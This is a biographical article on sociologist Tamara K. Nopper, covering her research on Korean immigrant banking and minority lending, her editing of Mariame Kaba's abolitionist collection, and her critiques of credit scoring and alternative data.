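# Tamara K. Nopper, sociologist of race, credit and the economy

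## Training, teaching posts and editorial work

Tamara K. Nopper is an American sociologist, writer and editor who teaches at Rhode Island College, a public college in Providence. Most of her research concerns race and access to money. She has studied how banks and government agencies supported Korean immigrant businesses, how companies score borrowers and, more recently, how employers' wellness programmes affect workers. She also writes and lectures about policing and crime statistics, and she edited a bestselling book by the prison abolitionist Mariame Kaba.

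The background to much of this is the racial wealth gap, the difference in wealth between racial groups, especially between white and Black households in the United States. Families with little wealth often borrow for things that richer families pay for outright, so loan terms matter more to them. Those terms depend heavily on the credit score, a number lenders use to estimate how likely a borrower is to miss payments or default, and to approve and price loans accordingly. Fintech (financial technology) here refers mainly to newer online lenders that use software to judge borrowers.

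### Posts and fellowships

Nopper took her doctorate in sociology at Temple University in Philadelphia. The Rhode Island College staff directory does not give the year or title of her dissertation, but she had the degree by the autumn of 2014, the date of the author's note in *Revisiting “Black–Korean Conflict” and the “Myth of Special Assistance”* (Nopper 2014). In that note she described herself as an adjunct lecturer at both Temple and the University of Pennsylvania. Adjuncts teach on temporary contracts, usually course by course. She had already interviewed bankers and government business advisers between 2004 and 2006, and had published four articles on Korean immigrant business and minority lending from 2009 to 2011, three of them in *Critical Sociology*.

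Nopper's work on credit scoring came later. The Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies' *Tamara K. Nopper* lists among her publications a June 2019 chapter on FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, and two August 2020 pieces for Data for Progress, a left-leaning think tank and polling organisation. Data for Progress also made her a fellow. The undated author's note in Haymarket Books' *Tamara K. Nopper* describes the fellowship in the present tense and mentions work she published in October 2020, so she was still a fellow that month or later. The fellowship had ended by November 2022.

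On 10 November 2022, Nopper was an associate professor of sociology at Rhode Island College, according to *Crime Data and Policing Data as Open Data* (2022), a notice of her lecture at the University of North Carolina from CITAP, a research centre there. The college's directory also lists her as an associate professor. The Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies, where she is an affiliate, lists her as an assistant professor on an undated page. Organisations update such pages irregularly, so the two titles do not show what year she was promoted.

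At the college, she teaches courses on the family, the sociology of race and ethnicity, law and society, crime and criminal justice, and social data analysis. She has also taught in Asian American Studies and Ethnic Studies, and has worked and volunteered for Asian American community groups and anti-war organisations, according to the Asian American Writers’ Workshop's *Tamara K. Nopper*.

Nopper was a 2021–2022 faculty fellow at Data & Society, a research institute in New York that studies the social effects of data-centric technology. The institute's *2021-2022 Faculty Fellows Call* invited applications for two places, both for projects on race. Sareeta Amrute, until then the institute's director of research, had the idea for the cohort. According to its *Announcing Our Next Director of Research* (2021), she wanted more scholars to study how technology contributes to racism and racial hierarchies,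 and what Black, Brown and Indigenous communities could teach about improving technology.

In the end there were three fellows: Nopper, Chaz Arnett and Murali Shanmugavelan. They looked back on the year with Amrute and the postdoctoral researcher Tiara Roxanne in Data & Society's *In Fellowship* (2022), a conversation recorded that June. The group had worked on research methods, developed curricula, organised panels and swapped recipes. At one of the panels, on 25 May 2022, Nopper and Arnett discussed race, surveillance and resistance with Alyx Goodwin and Raúl Carrillo. The panel was part of a series on the "datafied state", and Nopper also helped to devise and run methods workshops on that subject.

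She then stayed on in another role, and by November 2022 she was a senior researcher for Labor Futures, the institute's programme on work, alongside her professorship. Data & Society lists the programme's past subjects as the digital surveillance of workers, algorithmic inequality and the erosion of labour standards by gig platforms. Nopper contributed a group of publications on wellness and work. She has since left that post too. Data & Society's *Tamara K. Nopper*, an undated but evidently later profile, lists her as an affiliate and describes both earlier roles in the past tense. At some point in these years, before November 2022, she was also a member of the first cohort of New York University's Institute for Public Interest Technology.

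### Editing Mariame Kaba

Nopper edited *We Do This 'Til We Free Us: Abolitionist Organizing and Transforming Justice*, a collection of Mariame Kaba's writings and interviews that Haymarket Books published in February 2021. Kaba, an organiser and educator, founded or co-founded Project NIA, Survived and Punished, the Chicago Freedom School and Interrupting Criminalization, among other groups. For most of her adult life she preferred to work in the background. In *What Are We Going to Do About It?*, an interview for the news site Truthout, she told Obiofuma that she began putting her name on her work after a friend pointed out that she was spending long hours in archives recovering the histories of Black women while erasing herself from history.

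Prison abolitionists want to replace prisons and policing, rather than reform them, with other ways to prevent and respond to harm. They oppose what they call the prison industrial complex, which includes police, prisons, surveillance and the interests that sustain them. In Rhode Island College's *RIC Prof. is Editor of New York Times Bestseller on Abolition Politics*, Nopper explained that abolitionists also reject ankle monitors and electronic detention, because a person who wears a monitor at home is still under carceral control. She argues that under the present system, the measures people are told will fix harm are "actually causing new harms".

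Kaba expects people to go on hurting each other after abolition, and she wants to change the response. She told Obiofuma that some abolitionists do expect a future free of harm but that she is not one of them, and her short story "Justice", included in the book, depicts violence in a near-utopia without police. Her essays try to describe other responses to harm. After police killed Breonna Taylor, a Black woman in Louisville, Kaba and Andrea Ritchie argued for firing the officers, barring them from positions of power and compensating the family, all without demanding prosecution. In the case of the singer R. Kelly, whose conviction many self-described abolitionists had cheered, her suggestions included ending his music career and dividing the income from his songs among the survivors. These proposals all apply after the fact and leave open how to stop someone who is dangerous now. When people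 say they would still call the police in an emergency, Kaba asks why no other well-funded option exists.

Haymarket had been asking Kaba for a book for years, and she had always said no. In the summer of 2020, after the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, the publisher tried again and this time suggested that she work with Nopper. Kaba agreed after about a week. In her introduction, Nopper links Kaba's decision to that period. *Community Review of Mariame Kaba’s We Do This ‘Til We Free Us*, by Kamil, Valentin and Castro Almandina, quotes her as writing that broader conversations about abolition picked up as calls to defund the police accelerated, and that the aim was for "as many people as possible to learn more about abolition".

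The book came out well under a year after that request, which was possible because most of the text already existed. Its seven parts collect op-eds, essays, podcast interviews and practical lists from about a decade. The opening piece, for readers new to the idea, had appeared in the online magazine LEVEL only in October 2020. The book also includes a *New York Times* op-ed from June 2020 and a widely shared 2014 list of police reforms that readers should always oppose. Kaba wrote several of the pieces with other people, and a second person speaks throughout the interviews.

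Gathering material was therefore a large part of the editor's job, and Nopper emphasised it to her college. She called herself an educator at heart, someone who thinks about "how to gather information that will help people make thoughtful analyses", and said the book put that information in one place for a general audience. She also took the job because she admired Kaba and wanted to work with her. Kaba recalled that she had "pushed to include" the short story, so she, Nopper and the publisher presumably discussed the contents. Kaba presents the whole book as a collaboration with many other people, though her name is on the cover.

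*We Do This ’Til We Free Us* became a *New York Times* bestseller, and a Spanish translation followed. Kelly (2022), in *Review of We Do This ‘Til We Free Us*, identified the part on reforms as the book's core and praised Kaba for staying grounded in present conditions while describing a very different world. The reviewer for *College & Research Libraries*, in *Mariame Kaba. We Do This ’Til We Free Us*, found the book accessible, which had been Nopper's aim as editor.

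This praise comes largely from people who already shared the book's politics. Kelly had spent fifteen years in a Philadelphia collective that worked on sexual assault without the police, and the *South Side Weekly* reviewers in Chicago included organisers and a member of a mutual aid group. Rubi Valentin gives the most searching response, in the Chicago review. A relative had murdered Valentin's nineteen-year-old uncle in Mexico, and the police there made no arrests. When Valentin brought up abolition at a family party, an aunt replied that people who started again from nothing would only recreate the same systems. Valentin worried that the aunt was right, and concluded that the book was a good place to start thinking but did not have all the answers. Kelly's review does not mention Nopper. Reviews of one person's collected writing often leave out the editor, so the book's reception is better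 evidence of Kaba's standing than of Nopper's skill as an editor.

### Data stories for Colin Kaepernick

While the Kaba book was in preparation, Nopper also researched and wrote data stories, short pieces that use statistics to make an argument, for "Abolition for the People". The project was led by Colin Kaepernick, the former American football quarterback who knelt during the national anthem in 2016 to protest racial injustice and police brutality. His publishing company produced the series with LEVEL.

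Jermaine Hall, LEVEL's editor-in-chief, described the making of the series *Abolition for the People* in LEVEL's *How it feels to work with Colin Kaepernick*. Hall's team pitched a collaboration in March 2020, expecting a celebrity guest editor who would approve a list of stories and send some tweets, but Kaepernick brought his own outline to the second meeting. The series comprised thirty stories published over four weeks in October 2020, with the last week reserved for solutions. Community Resource Hub's *Abolition for the People* contrasts the project's position with that of reformers who want stricter rules on the use of force or better protocols for body cameras. Kaepernick Publishing turned the series into a book in 2021. A library record for the book, Kaepernick (2021), *Abolition for the People*, lists Nopper's "Truth about 'Officer Friendly'" among the contributions. Officer Friendly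 was a programme that sent police officers into American schools to win children's trust.

Kaba's June 2020 op-ed, which Nopper included in the book she edited, has a good example of how abolitionists use crime figures. Kaba wrote that police spend most of their time on noise complaints, parking and traffic tickets and other non-criminal matters. She supported this with an estimate from the sociologist Alex Vitale that the great majority of officers make one felony arrest a year. She uses the estimate to make readers who picture the police mainly catching violent criminals ask what officers do the rest of the year, and whether someone without a gun could do it. The figure is effective, but it counts only arrests. A defender of the police would point out that it does not show how much crime an officer's presence deters or how many hours a single serious case takes.

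Nopper has her own reservations about this kind of material. She began her lecture at North Carolina with a distinction from Kaba's work between reforms that treat policing as a public good that can be improved and reforms that make it easier to abolish policing eventually. She then applied this distinction to data. She used the term data entrepreneurialism in discussing the many organisations that now offer better ways to measure crime or to make policing more efficient. Campaigners for racial justice often ask for more policing data too, and in her view those demands can end up justifying policing in new ways.

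That warning is in some tension with a series of data stories against the police. The likeliest way to reconcile them is that a writer can use existing figures against an institution without asking it to collect more. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because showing that police treat Black people worse requires records of whom they stop and arrest, and the police keep most of those records. CITAP's account of the lecture does not include an answer to this problem.

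### The "Race and Money" forum

Nopper's other editorial project was "Race and Money", a forum, or set of pieces on one theme, that she guest-edited for *Critical Sociology*. The journal had published three of her early articles. CITAP described the forum as "recently published" in November 2022. Its subject connects her earliest research, on who lent to Korean shopkeepers, with her later work on credit scores.

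## Interviews with Korean bankers and government business advisers

By the early 1990s many Korean immigrants ran shops in Black neighbourhoods of American cities, and some of their Black neighbours wondered where the shop owners had got the money. Many Black people struggled to get business loans, and some concluded that banks and the government were giving Koreans special help. The dispute became much more prominent after Black New Yorkers boycotted Korean stores in Flatbush, Brooklyn, in 1990 and many Koreans lost property in the Los Angeles riots of 1992.

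In a 2014 article for the journal *Kalfou*, Nopper reviews the arguments of several scholars who called the belief a myth. Edward Chang wrote that the claim was "absolutely false", though Nopper could not tell whether he based this on his interviews with Korean merchants. Jennifer Lee interviewed seventy-five Black, Jewish and Korean merchants in New York and Philadelphia, and only Black merchants reported loans from banks or government agencies. Pyong Gap Min, a sociologist at Queens College in New York, saw the claim as scapegoating. In these scholars' view, Korean shopkeepers relied on savings and on help from other Koreans, including loans from relatives and friends and money from rotating credit associations, whose members pay into a common pot and take turns drawing from it.

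*Sources of Start-up Capital for Post-1965 Asian Immigrant Businesses*, a set of slides by Min, reports his 1982 survey of 159 Korean businesses in Atlanta. Savings made in the United States supplied at least part of the start-up money for 77% of the businesses, and loans from relatives and friends did so for 44%. Banks or government supplied some of the money for 18%, compared with only 3% for rotating credit associations. Six of the eight Korean banks in Nopper's later table opened after the survey. Min adds that many Asian immigrants had recently turned to homeland or ethnic banks, where they faced no language barrier and simpler credit checks.

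### Asking the lenders

Nopper's main objection was that most studies had asked borrowers where their money came from, and few had asked lenders. She suggested that Korean owners might play down their use of banks to keep up an image of Koreans as self-sufficient. Asking only about loans also misses other kinds of help, such as business advice and introductions. If researchers leave institutions out, the difference between Black and Korean business starts to look cultural.

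Between 2004 and 2006, Nopper interviewed forty people, mostly about work in Los Angeles or New York. Twenty-eight worked for Korean banks, as lenders, credit analysts, trade officers, compliance officers and managers. She counted a bank as Korean if Koreans or Korean Americans made up at least half its board, its senior management included Koreans, and its promotional material named Korean Americans as its market. She identified fourteen such banks in the country and interviewed staff at eleven. She did fifteen of the bank interviews by telephone because money was short. The other twelve interviewees advised businesses at federally backed centres in Los Angeles.

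Bankers know things that borrowers don't, such as who applies for loans and what the bank will accept as security, but their knowledge is limited to their own customers. Nearly all the bankers Nopper interviewed said that Koreans made up 80 to 90% of their clientele, but this could be true even if most Korean shopkeepers had never borrowed from a bank. Bankers and advisers also have reasons to present their work well, and Nopper allows that some may not have believed what they told her.

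### Loans against property in South Korea

The Korean banks sought out Korean customers. One tracked which cities a Korean airline flew to, as a sign of where Koreans were settling. Its competitors also often chose branch locations by the size of the local Korean population. The banks' borrowers owned dry cleaners, delis, liquor stores and nail salons, and the more established ones wanted to move up to supermarkets or franchises. Bankers put the average small-business loan at $150,000, though one bank had lent $2 million to a deli owner.

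They also practised relationship banking, lending based on personal dealings and broad knowledge of the customer as well as formal records. This helps a recent immigrant who may have run a business for years in Seoul but has little or no credit history in the United States. Staff spoke Korean and followed banking customs familiar from South Korea. A few banks accepted an apartment, house, commercial building or bank deposit in South Korea as security for an American loan. A bank with offices in both countries could verify the property, and sometimes the applicant's business and credit history there, so these loans came mainly from banks chartered in South Korea. Some Korean American banks planned to open branches there. Zonta (2015), in *Are U.S.-Chartered Chinese and Korean Banks Resilient*, cites Nopper's 2009 article on Korean banking for this use of overseas offices.

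This lending practice is the closest thing in the article to a special advantage. Anyone with suitable property in South Korea could in principle use it, but hardly any African Americans have such property. Nopper argues that even a Black-owned bank with the same assets could not offer an equivalent, because slavery destroyed the ties abroad that such lending needs. The practice does not help poor Korean immigrants either. Chinese banks in the United States do something similar. Nopper does not say how many loans the banks made this way, so the practice may have financed many shops or very few.

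The bankers Nopper interviewed also said that large American banks were beginning to court immigrants. Zonta's figures support this for Los Angeles. Between 2004 and 2014, deposits at Korean banks in the city's Korean neighbourhoods grew by 48% after inflation, while deposits there at four of the largest American banks more than tripled. In New York, the Korean banks grew faster than the four American banks. Nopper's interviews thus cover a period when Korean banks in Los Angeles had less competition for these customers than they did later.

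### Advisers in Koreatown

On the government side, the study covers two federal agencies that work through local partners. The Minority Business Development Agency supports minority-owned firms, while the Small Business Administration (SBA) supports small firms regardless of who owns them, partly by guaranteeing bank loans. Nopper focused on one partner of each agency. Both had offices in Los Angeles's Koreatown, near the headquarters of several Korean banks.

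The Minority Business Enterprise Center, which operated with the University of Southern California, reported that half its clients were Korean. It ran Fast Trac, an eight-week business course offered in English, Spanish and Korean, which cost $495 and led to a non-credit certificate from the university. The teacher of the Korean version, who had a doctorate in management and a syndicated radio show, wrote case studies about Korean businesses, and Korean bank presidents and loan officers sometimes came to speak. The Korean version was useful but small. It had twenty places and ran twice a year, so about forty people a year could take it, in a metropolitan area with more than 38,000 Korean-owned firms.

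The centre's advisers brought applicants to the Korean banks and negotiated for them, and the banks offered favourable rates in return. Some bank presidents gave money for the centre's programmes and used its seminars to explain how to get a loan. Asian community groups had set up the Asian Pacific Islander Small Business Program, an SBA partner, after the 1992 riots. Its Koreatown site, where about 90% of the business clients were Korean immigrants, also referred clients to Korean banks, and the banks helped to fund the programme.

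Non-Koreans benefited from these connections too. One adviser said that when he sought a loan for an African American restaurant business with eighty outlets on the East Coast, Korean banks offered the best terms. Another said that the banks "don't discriminate against money". The restaurant example suggests that Korean banks were not entirely closed to Black borrowers, but a chain of that size is not a typical applicant, and one adviser thought that some Black clients might not approach a Korean bank without someone to speak for them.

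Nopper analyses the advisers' explanations using the term typification, which she takes from the sociologists Alejandro Portes and Rubén Rumbaut. It refers to the process by which people with power and resources perceive and assess an ethnic group, which affects what the group receives. The advisers described Koreans as insular, hard to reach and "underserved", and therefore deserving of a programme in their own language. When she asked whether Fast Trac was organised by race, staff corrected her and said it was organised by language, although nearly everyone who wants a business course in Korean is Korean.

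She contrasts this with the treatment of African Americans, whose difficulties others often blame on faults in the group. Her interviews support the Korean half of the contrast well, but she relies on earlier scholarship for the other half because she did not set out to compare how the agencies dealt with Black and Korean clients. Language and location could also explain a good deal, even without assuming a favourable view of Koreans. Nopper replies that the location needs explaining too, because a federal partner had ended up in the centre of Korean banking in Southern California and its staff did not ask why.

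### Bank assets and business receipts

At the end of 2009, the eight Korean banks in Nopper's table held about $15.1 billion in assets. (She had studied eleven and says two had since closed, which would leave nine; she does not explain the difference.) The forty-two Black-owned institutions registered with the federal deposit insurer held 53% as much in total, so the average Korean bank was about ten times the size of the average Black-owned one. All of them were small compared with the big national banks, where people of any race could also apply.

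The gap between the businesses was also large. The first four rows of this table are figures Nopper cites from the 2002 census of business owners, and the last row is this report's own calculation.

| | Korean-owned firms | Black-owned firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 157,688 | 1,197,567 |
| Share with employees | 36% | 8% |
| Average receipts, firms with employees | $723,473 | $696,158 |
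| Average receipts, firms without employees | $56,320 | $20,708 |
| Average receipts, all firms (calculated) | about $296,000 | about $75,000 |

The overall average for Korean or Black firms combines the average receipts of firms with employees and firms without, weighted by each type's share of firms. For Korean firms that is 0.36 × $723,473 + 0.64 × $56,320, or about $296,000. The same calculation gives about $75,000 for Black firms, so the gap is roughly $222,000. If 36% of Black firms had employees, and average receipts with and without employees stayed the same, the Black average would rise to about $264,000, closing about 85% of the gap.

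Black firms with employees took in nearly as much as Korean ones, but a far smaller share of Black firms had employees. Lack of capital is a plausible reason, because an owner usually has to pay for staff and larger premises before the extra sales arrive. The census figures can't confirm this, and the two groups may also have been in different lines of business.

If Korean owners are more likely to hire, whom they hire also matters. In *Black Unemployment in the Multiracial Small Business Industry*, a commentary for Black Agenda Report, Nopper (2011) complained that most academic studies leave out hiring discrimination by immigrant entrepreneurs of colour.

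### How far the evidence goes

Nopper found no bank loans or government loan packages reserved for Koreans, as in the literal version of the rumour, and she says she had not expected to find any. She did find that banks and publicly funded advisers in Los Angeles worked together to reach Korean immigrants, which gives a looser version of the rumour much more support. Scholars who stressed Korean self-reliance had mostly ignored this outreach.

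Nopper does not compare loan applications by race, so she does not establish whether a Korean applicant was more likely to get a loan than a Black applicant with the same sales, savings and credit record. She could not have made this comparison from the banks' files, because rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from collecting the race of applicants for most business loans.

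Timothy Bates's *Financing Small Business Creation* (1996) looks at borrowers and gives some support to both sides. Bates found that Korean and Chinese immigrants raised most of their borrowed start-up money from financial institutions and that friends and community groups were not a major source, which agrees with Nopper. But the largest single source of start-up money was the owners' own household wealth, as Min would expect. After allowing for differences between firms and owners, Bates also found that Korean and Chinese immigrants had less access to loans than non-minority owners or Asian Americans born in the country. Neither comparison group was Black, so these results don't settle the original complaint. Koreans could have had less access to loans than white borrowers but more than Black borrowers.

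Lending records also cast some doubt on Nopper's argument that the banks helped working-class immigrants as well as richer ones. Hum (2011) examined public records, mainly for New York, in *The Changing Landscape of Asian Entrepreneurship, Minority Banks, and Community Development*. Korean banks made 169 of the 193 SBA-backed loans that minority banks issued in New York State in the 2011 fiscal year, but those loans averaged about $870,000, three times the average at non-minority banks. Hum also looked at loans of up to $1 million from Nara and Hanmi, two large Korean banks based in Los Angeles. In 2009 only about a third of these went to businesses with annual revenue below $1 million. A typical corner shop's revenue is well below that. The records do not identify the borrowers' ethnicity, but they suggest that established owners received much of the money.

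### The exchange with Min and Park

Nopper had already discussed much of this in a 2010 article in *Critical Sociology*, where she examined how "institutional actors", meaning people at banks and agencies, explained Korean business success. She linked their explanations to colour-blind racism, sociologists' term for justifying or maintaining racial inequality without openly appealing to race, for instance by talking about culture or language. The Fast Trac staff who said their course was about language are the sort of case she had in mind.

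Min and the anthropologist Kyeyoung Park both replied later that year, and the journal printed Nopper's answer in the same issue. Min's title, as listed in Queens College's *Recent Publications*, puts both "disadvantage thesis" and "colorblind racism" in quotation marks, which suggests that he accepted neither label. In his slides, though, Min defends the disadvantage thesis, the view that Korean immigrants have trouble getting money from banks and government. He writes that new immigrants usually cannot get loans from commercial banks and that American banks should make special efforts to reach them. Nopper thinks this emphasis hides the institutions that do lend to Koreans. She complains that researchers had been looking in the wrong place, which fits her title, "Where to Look".

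Much of the disagreement between Min and Nopper comes from whom they compare immigrants with. Min looks at what an immigrant lacks compared with an established American borrower, while Nopper looks at what the same immigrant has that a Black American doesn't. Both can be right, and Bates's results on household wealth and access to loans are consistent with that.

In earlier work with Jessica Kim on Koreatown, which Nopper discusses in the *Kalfou* article, Park argued that Korean banks financed large developments that harmed working-class residents and small Korean businesses, including the shopkeepers the banks are supposed to have helped. Hum's figures give this some support. In March 2011, Asian American banks as a group had 81% of their lending in real estate, most of it commercial, and only 17% in business loans. Nopper accepts that the harm is real but answers that the same banks also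 brought small owners and poorer Koreans into a network of lenders and advisers. This is true of the people her respondents described, but it does not settle whether the gains outweighed the higher rents.

In a 2011 article, she extended the argument to the government, calling the SBA's approach to minority business lending a "new" colour-blind racism. She later summarised her view as being that agencies take race into account without addressing racial disparities. An agency can run a programme for "minorities", count Korean and Black owners together, and report success while Black owners gain little. She also found that some agencies directed their outreach to places where banks and businesses already clustered, such as Koreatown. She argues that Black neighbourhoods generally lacked such clusters. Comparing approvals and refusals for each group, among applicants of similar financial strength,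 would test this argument.

Hum cited Min, Park and Nopper together on the lack of data about how much minority banks support small and immigrant businesses. The law on collecting such data has since changed. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) page *Small business lending rulemaking*, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to collect and report data on credit applications from women-owned, minority-owned and small businesses. The CFPB issued its first full rule in May 2023 and replaced it with a narrower one on 1 May 2026. Lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. The first reports are due in 2029.

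The new data will be only partly useful for this dispute. According to another law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*, the bureau dropped loan prices, reasons for refusal and the detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity. Researchers should be able to compare Asian with Black applicants, but not to identify Korean applicants.

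## Credit scoring: industry documents, a voter survey and a statement to Congress

The most likely link between Nopper's research on Korean banks and her work on credit scores is the problem of borrowers with little or no credit record. Some Korean banks could check an immigrant's credit history in South Korea, while some online lenders looked at Facebook friends. This link is an inference, but the two projects did overlap. The biography published with her talk on FICO, *Alternative Data, Credit Scoring, and Financial Freedom*, still lists Korean immigrant entrepreneurship as her current work.

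Nopper interviewed forty people for her earlier project, whereas her credit work relies mostly on company websites, senators' press releases, bills, testimony and regulators' reports. These documents are good evidence of how companies promote credit scores and what politicians hope to get from them, but they contain much less about what happened to borrowers.

### Digital character

Nopper's chapter "Digital Character in 'The Scored Society'" appeared in June 2019 in *Captivating Technology*, a collection on race and technology edited by sociologist Ruha Benjamin. The phrase "scored society" comes from a 2014 article by law professors Danielle Keats Citron and Frank Pasquale. Digital character is Nopper's own term for a digital profile that a company uses to infer someone's reliability, industriousness, morality and choice of relationships. She also wrote about credit data that year for Fast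 Company, Vice and Slate, according to the publications list of the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies.

FICO had given Nopper some reason to look at social media. Public Radio Tulsa (2015) relayed a *Financial Times* story that the company was considering data ranging from card repayments to what people volunteered on Facebook. The number of times someone wrote "wasted" in a profile supposedly helped predict repayment.

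*Alternative Data and the Future of Credit Scoring* (Nopper 2020), her report for Data for Progress, gives three examples of lenders that had gone further. LendUp checked how many friends applicants had on Facebook and Twitter and how often they interacted. Neo used LinkedIn contacts to predict how quickly a borrower who lost a job would find another. Moven also drew on social networks. All three come from a 2013 *Mother Jones* article, so they were already old when she used them.

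Lenders judged people's character long before Facebook existed. In the podcast interview *The Corporations Grading Your Every Financial Move with Tamara K. Nopper*, Weeks describes the Retail Credit Company of Atlanta, later renamed Equifax, which kept files on people's social, political and sexual lives. In the late 1960s it listed a Princeton professor as a morals risk because she lived with a man she had not married. The company's plan to computerise its files caused a scandal that led to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970.

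Nopper told Weeks that the maker of the FICO score, introduced in 1989, promoted it as a scientific answer to discrimination by loan officers. She accepts that the discrimination was real but thinks the industry used a valid complaint to sell a product that also does harm. She compares the score to the software that judges and police use to predict crime. In her FICO talk, she said that the industry presents credit as a matter of personal responsibility, which helps it justify collecting more data.

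### Why more data could hurt

Nopper's argument begins with people who have no credit score. A credit invisible person has no credit history with any of the three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). A credit unscorable person has a file too thin (fewer than three sources of payment information) or too old to produce a score. In 2015 the CFPB estimated that in 2010, 26 million adults were credit invisible and 19 million were unscorable, together almost a fifth of all adults. Black and Latino people were more likely than white and Asian people to be in either group. Lenders usually treat a missing score as a sign of high risk and refuse the loan.

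Black borrowers who do have scores tend to have lower ones. Weeks put the averages at 627 for Black Americans and 727 for white Americans. Part of Nopper's explanation is that low scores help to produce low scores. Someone without family wealth to fall back on is more likely to miss a payment, which lowers their score and leads to a higher interest rate and larger payments. Weeks suggested that a car buyer with a score of 720 might pay around 3% interest, and one with 620 at least 12%. On a five-year loan of $20,000, monthly payments would be about $359 at 3% and $445 at 12%, a total difference of about $5,100.

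Politicians of both parties have proposed alternative data as a remedy. The term covers information outside the bureaus' core files, from rent and utility payments to social media activity. As a presidential candidate in 2019, Kamala Harris wanted credit scores to count rent, phone and utility payments, partly to narrow the racial gap in home ownership. The Republican senator Tim Scott introduced a similar bill, and the House passed its own version in 2018. The idea appeals because ten years of on-time rent payments are some evidence that a family is reliable.

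Reporting rent and utility payments to credit bureaus can hurt people who pay late. A landlord may give a tenant an extra month, and a utility company may leave the power on after a missed bill, but if they report the late payment, the person's credit score may fall. Nopper quotes Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, who told Congress that having no credit history "could be better than a negative history". People short of money often have to choose which bill to pay late, and this reporting would show lenders more of those choices. Both Wu and Nopper distinguish financial data such as rent from data on web browsing and social media, but Nopper sees risks in the financial data too.

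She also asks who profits. The three credit bureaus created VantageScore Solutions in 2006 to compete with FICO. Its chief executive welcomed the Credit Score Competition Act of 2017, saying that competition would improve "fairness, transparency, and inclusiveness". The bill sought to make the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac consider scores other than FICO's. Nopper replies in her statement to Congress, *Credit Scoring and the Risk of Inclusion* (Nopper 2022), that inclusion here may mostly mean competition between companies. Borrowers are not the bureaus' customers and cannot opt out, so they have little power over whichever company wins.

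This is a fair reading of VantageScore's motives, but a company can profit from a change that also helps borrowers. The NAACP and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which do not sell credit scores, also supported the bill, as Nopper acknowledges in her 2020 report.

Nopper calls the resulting danger a visibility penalty, the harm people may suffer when a discriminatory system gains more information about them. She thinks the risk is greatest for Black people, whom American institutions have long watched and punished more than others. In much of this part of the statement, she asks what alternative data might do, and she writes in her 2020 report that longer-term audits may be needed, so the visibility penalty is best treated as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by following people whose rent or utility records were added to their files and counting how many got better loans, worse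 loans or new refusals.

### The July 2020 survey

Data for Progress surveyed likely voters online, in English, on 24 and 25 July 2020. Nopper reports a sample of 1,318 people, though the weighted total in the tables is 1,367. The figures below combine strong and moderate answers and leave out people who did not know.

| Proposal | All: for / against | Black respondents | White respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
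| Count rent, utility and phone payments | 56% / 28% | 43% / 38% | 58% / 27% |
| Count social media activity | 26% / 62% | 36% / 50% | 24% / 65% |
| Exclude medical debt | 61% / 27% | 57% / 28% | 63% / 25% |
| Publish how companies calculate scores | 68% / 19% | 50% / 30% | 71% / 16% |
| Create a public credit registry | 57% / 24% | 49% / 27% | 60% / 22% |

The rent question is the most interesting, because Black borrowers are among the people this data is meant to help, and Black respondents were less keen on it than white respondents. But there were only 184 Black respondents after weighting. Each of their percentages has a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference between 43% and 38% could be due to chance. The report does not show groups smaller than fifty and has no figures for Latino voters. A web survey of likely voters may also have missed many people without credit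 records.

Voters under 45 favoured the use of social media in credit scoring by 49% to 40%, while older voters opposed it by 71% to 16%. Women were much more opposed than men, and Nopper wonders whether they feared that companies would use their posts against them.

She warns policymakers not to treat the result on rent as a mandate. Both questions about alternative data included the claim that it would help people with limited credit histories, and neither mentioned the risks, so support may have reflected sympathy for those people more than approval of the method. The objection is a good one, but it also applies to the registry question, which described a registry as more transparent and free of for-profit companies and gave no drawbacks. Nopper nevertheless counts the answers as support for a registry.

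### A public registry, or no scores

The House Committee on Financial Services invited Nopper to comment in connection with its 27 October 2021 hearing on the CFPB. She did not testify in person. The committee's official record, *Bringing Consumer Protection Back* (2022), lists her contribution as a letter submitted by the chairwoman, Maxine Waters. Data & Society's web version is dated 16 February 2020, which must be a slip for 2022, since the letter discusses the 2021 hearing.

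In the statement, Nopper supports two bills to regulate credit reporting and gives qualified support to a public credit registry, a government-run alternative to the for-profit bureaus. The think tank Demos had proposed one, and Bernie Sanders's presidential platform had included one with a public algorithm meant to remove racial bias. Nopper doubts that an algorithm could remove that bias while the economy remains unequal. A government registry could also impose its own visibility penalty, so she wants more research on what alternative data, if any, it should hold.

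Nopper told Weeks that a registry was probably one of the better short-term options, provided that campaigners used it to start a larger argument. This applies Kaba's test for police reforms to credit scores, which Nopper would like to abolish. Rhode Island College's *In Remarks to U.S. House Committee, RIC Prof. Proposes Abolishing Credit Scoring* describes the economy she envisions, with free or affordable housing, free education and universal health care, so that people would not need loans for them.

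That would remove a lot of borrowing, but some people would still want loans for cars or shops, and lenders would need a way to choose among them. Before credit scores, lenders often relied on loan officers, whose prejudices Nopper describes. At the same hearing, Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, called for restoring relationship banking "in this era of big data". The Korean bankers Nopper interviewed lent this way, but mostly to people they already understood.

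Nopper's more immediate proposals dealt with debts people had little choice about. In 2020 she called for a pause in negative credit reporting during the pandemic. Congress had shelved a bill for a four-month pause, and the industry offered instead to mark missed payments with a natural-disaster code. Critics pointed out that the missed payments would still be in people's credit files.

She also wanted all medical debt removed from credit reports. The bureaus have since removed some of it, dropping paid medical collections in 2022 and medical collections under $500 in 2023. The CFPB issued a rule in January 2025 to keep medical debt out of the reports lenders use, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that July.

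### Evidence for and against alternative data

In *Don't let the hype over "social media scores" distract you*, Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and justice, argued against the fear that people's Facebook friends will determine whether they get a loan. It pointed out that social networks had begun blocking scoring companies from using their data. It thought campaigners should worry more about abusive debt collection, the shortage of safe short-term loans and the millions of people without enough credit history to be scored.

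The later history of the lenders in Nopper's report partly supports Upturn. Moven closed its consumer accounts in 2020. LendUp stopped making new loans under a December 2021 settlement with the CFPB, which had accused it of misleading customers about the benefits of repeat borrowing. The case did not concern its use of social media. Nopper's work on social media, which attracted headlines, has therefore dated most, but her warning about rent and utility bills does not depend on Facebook.

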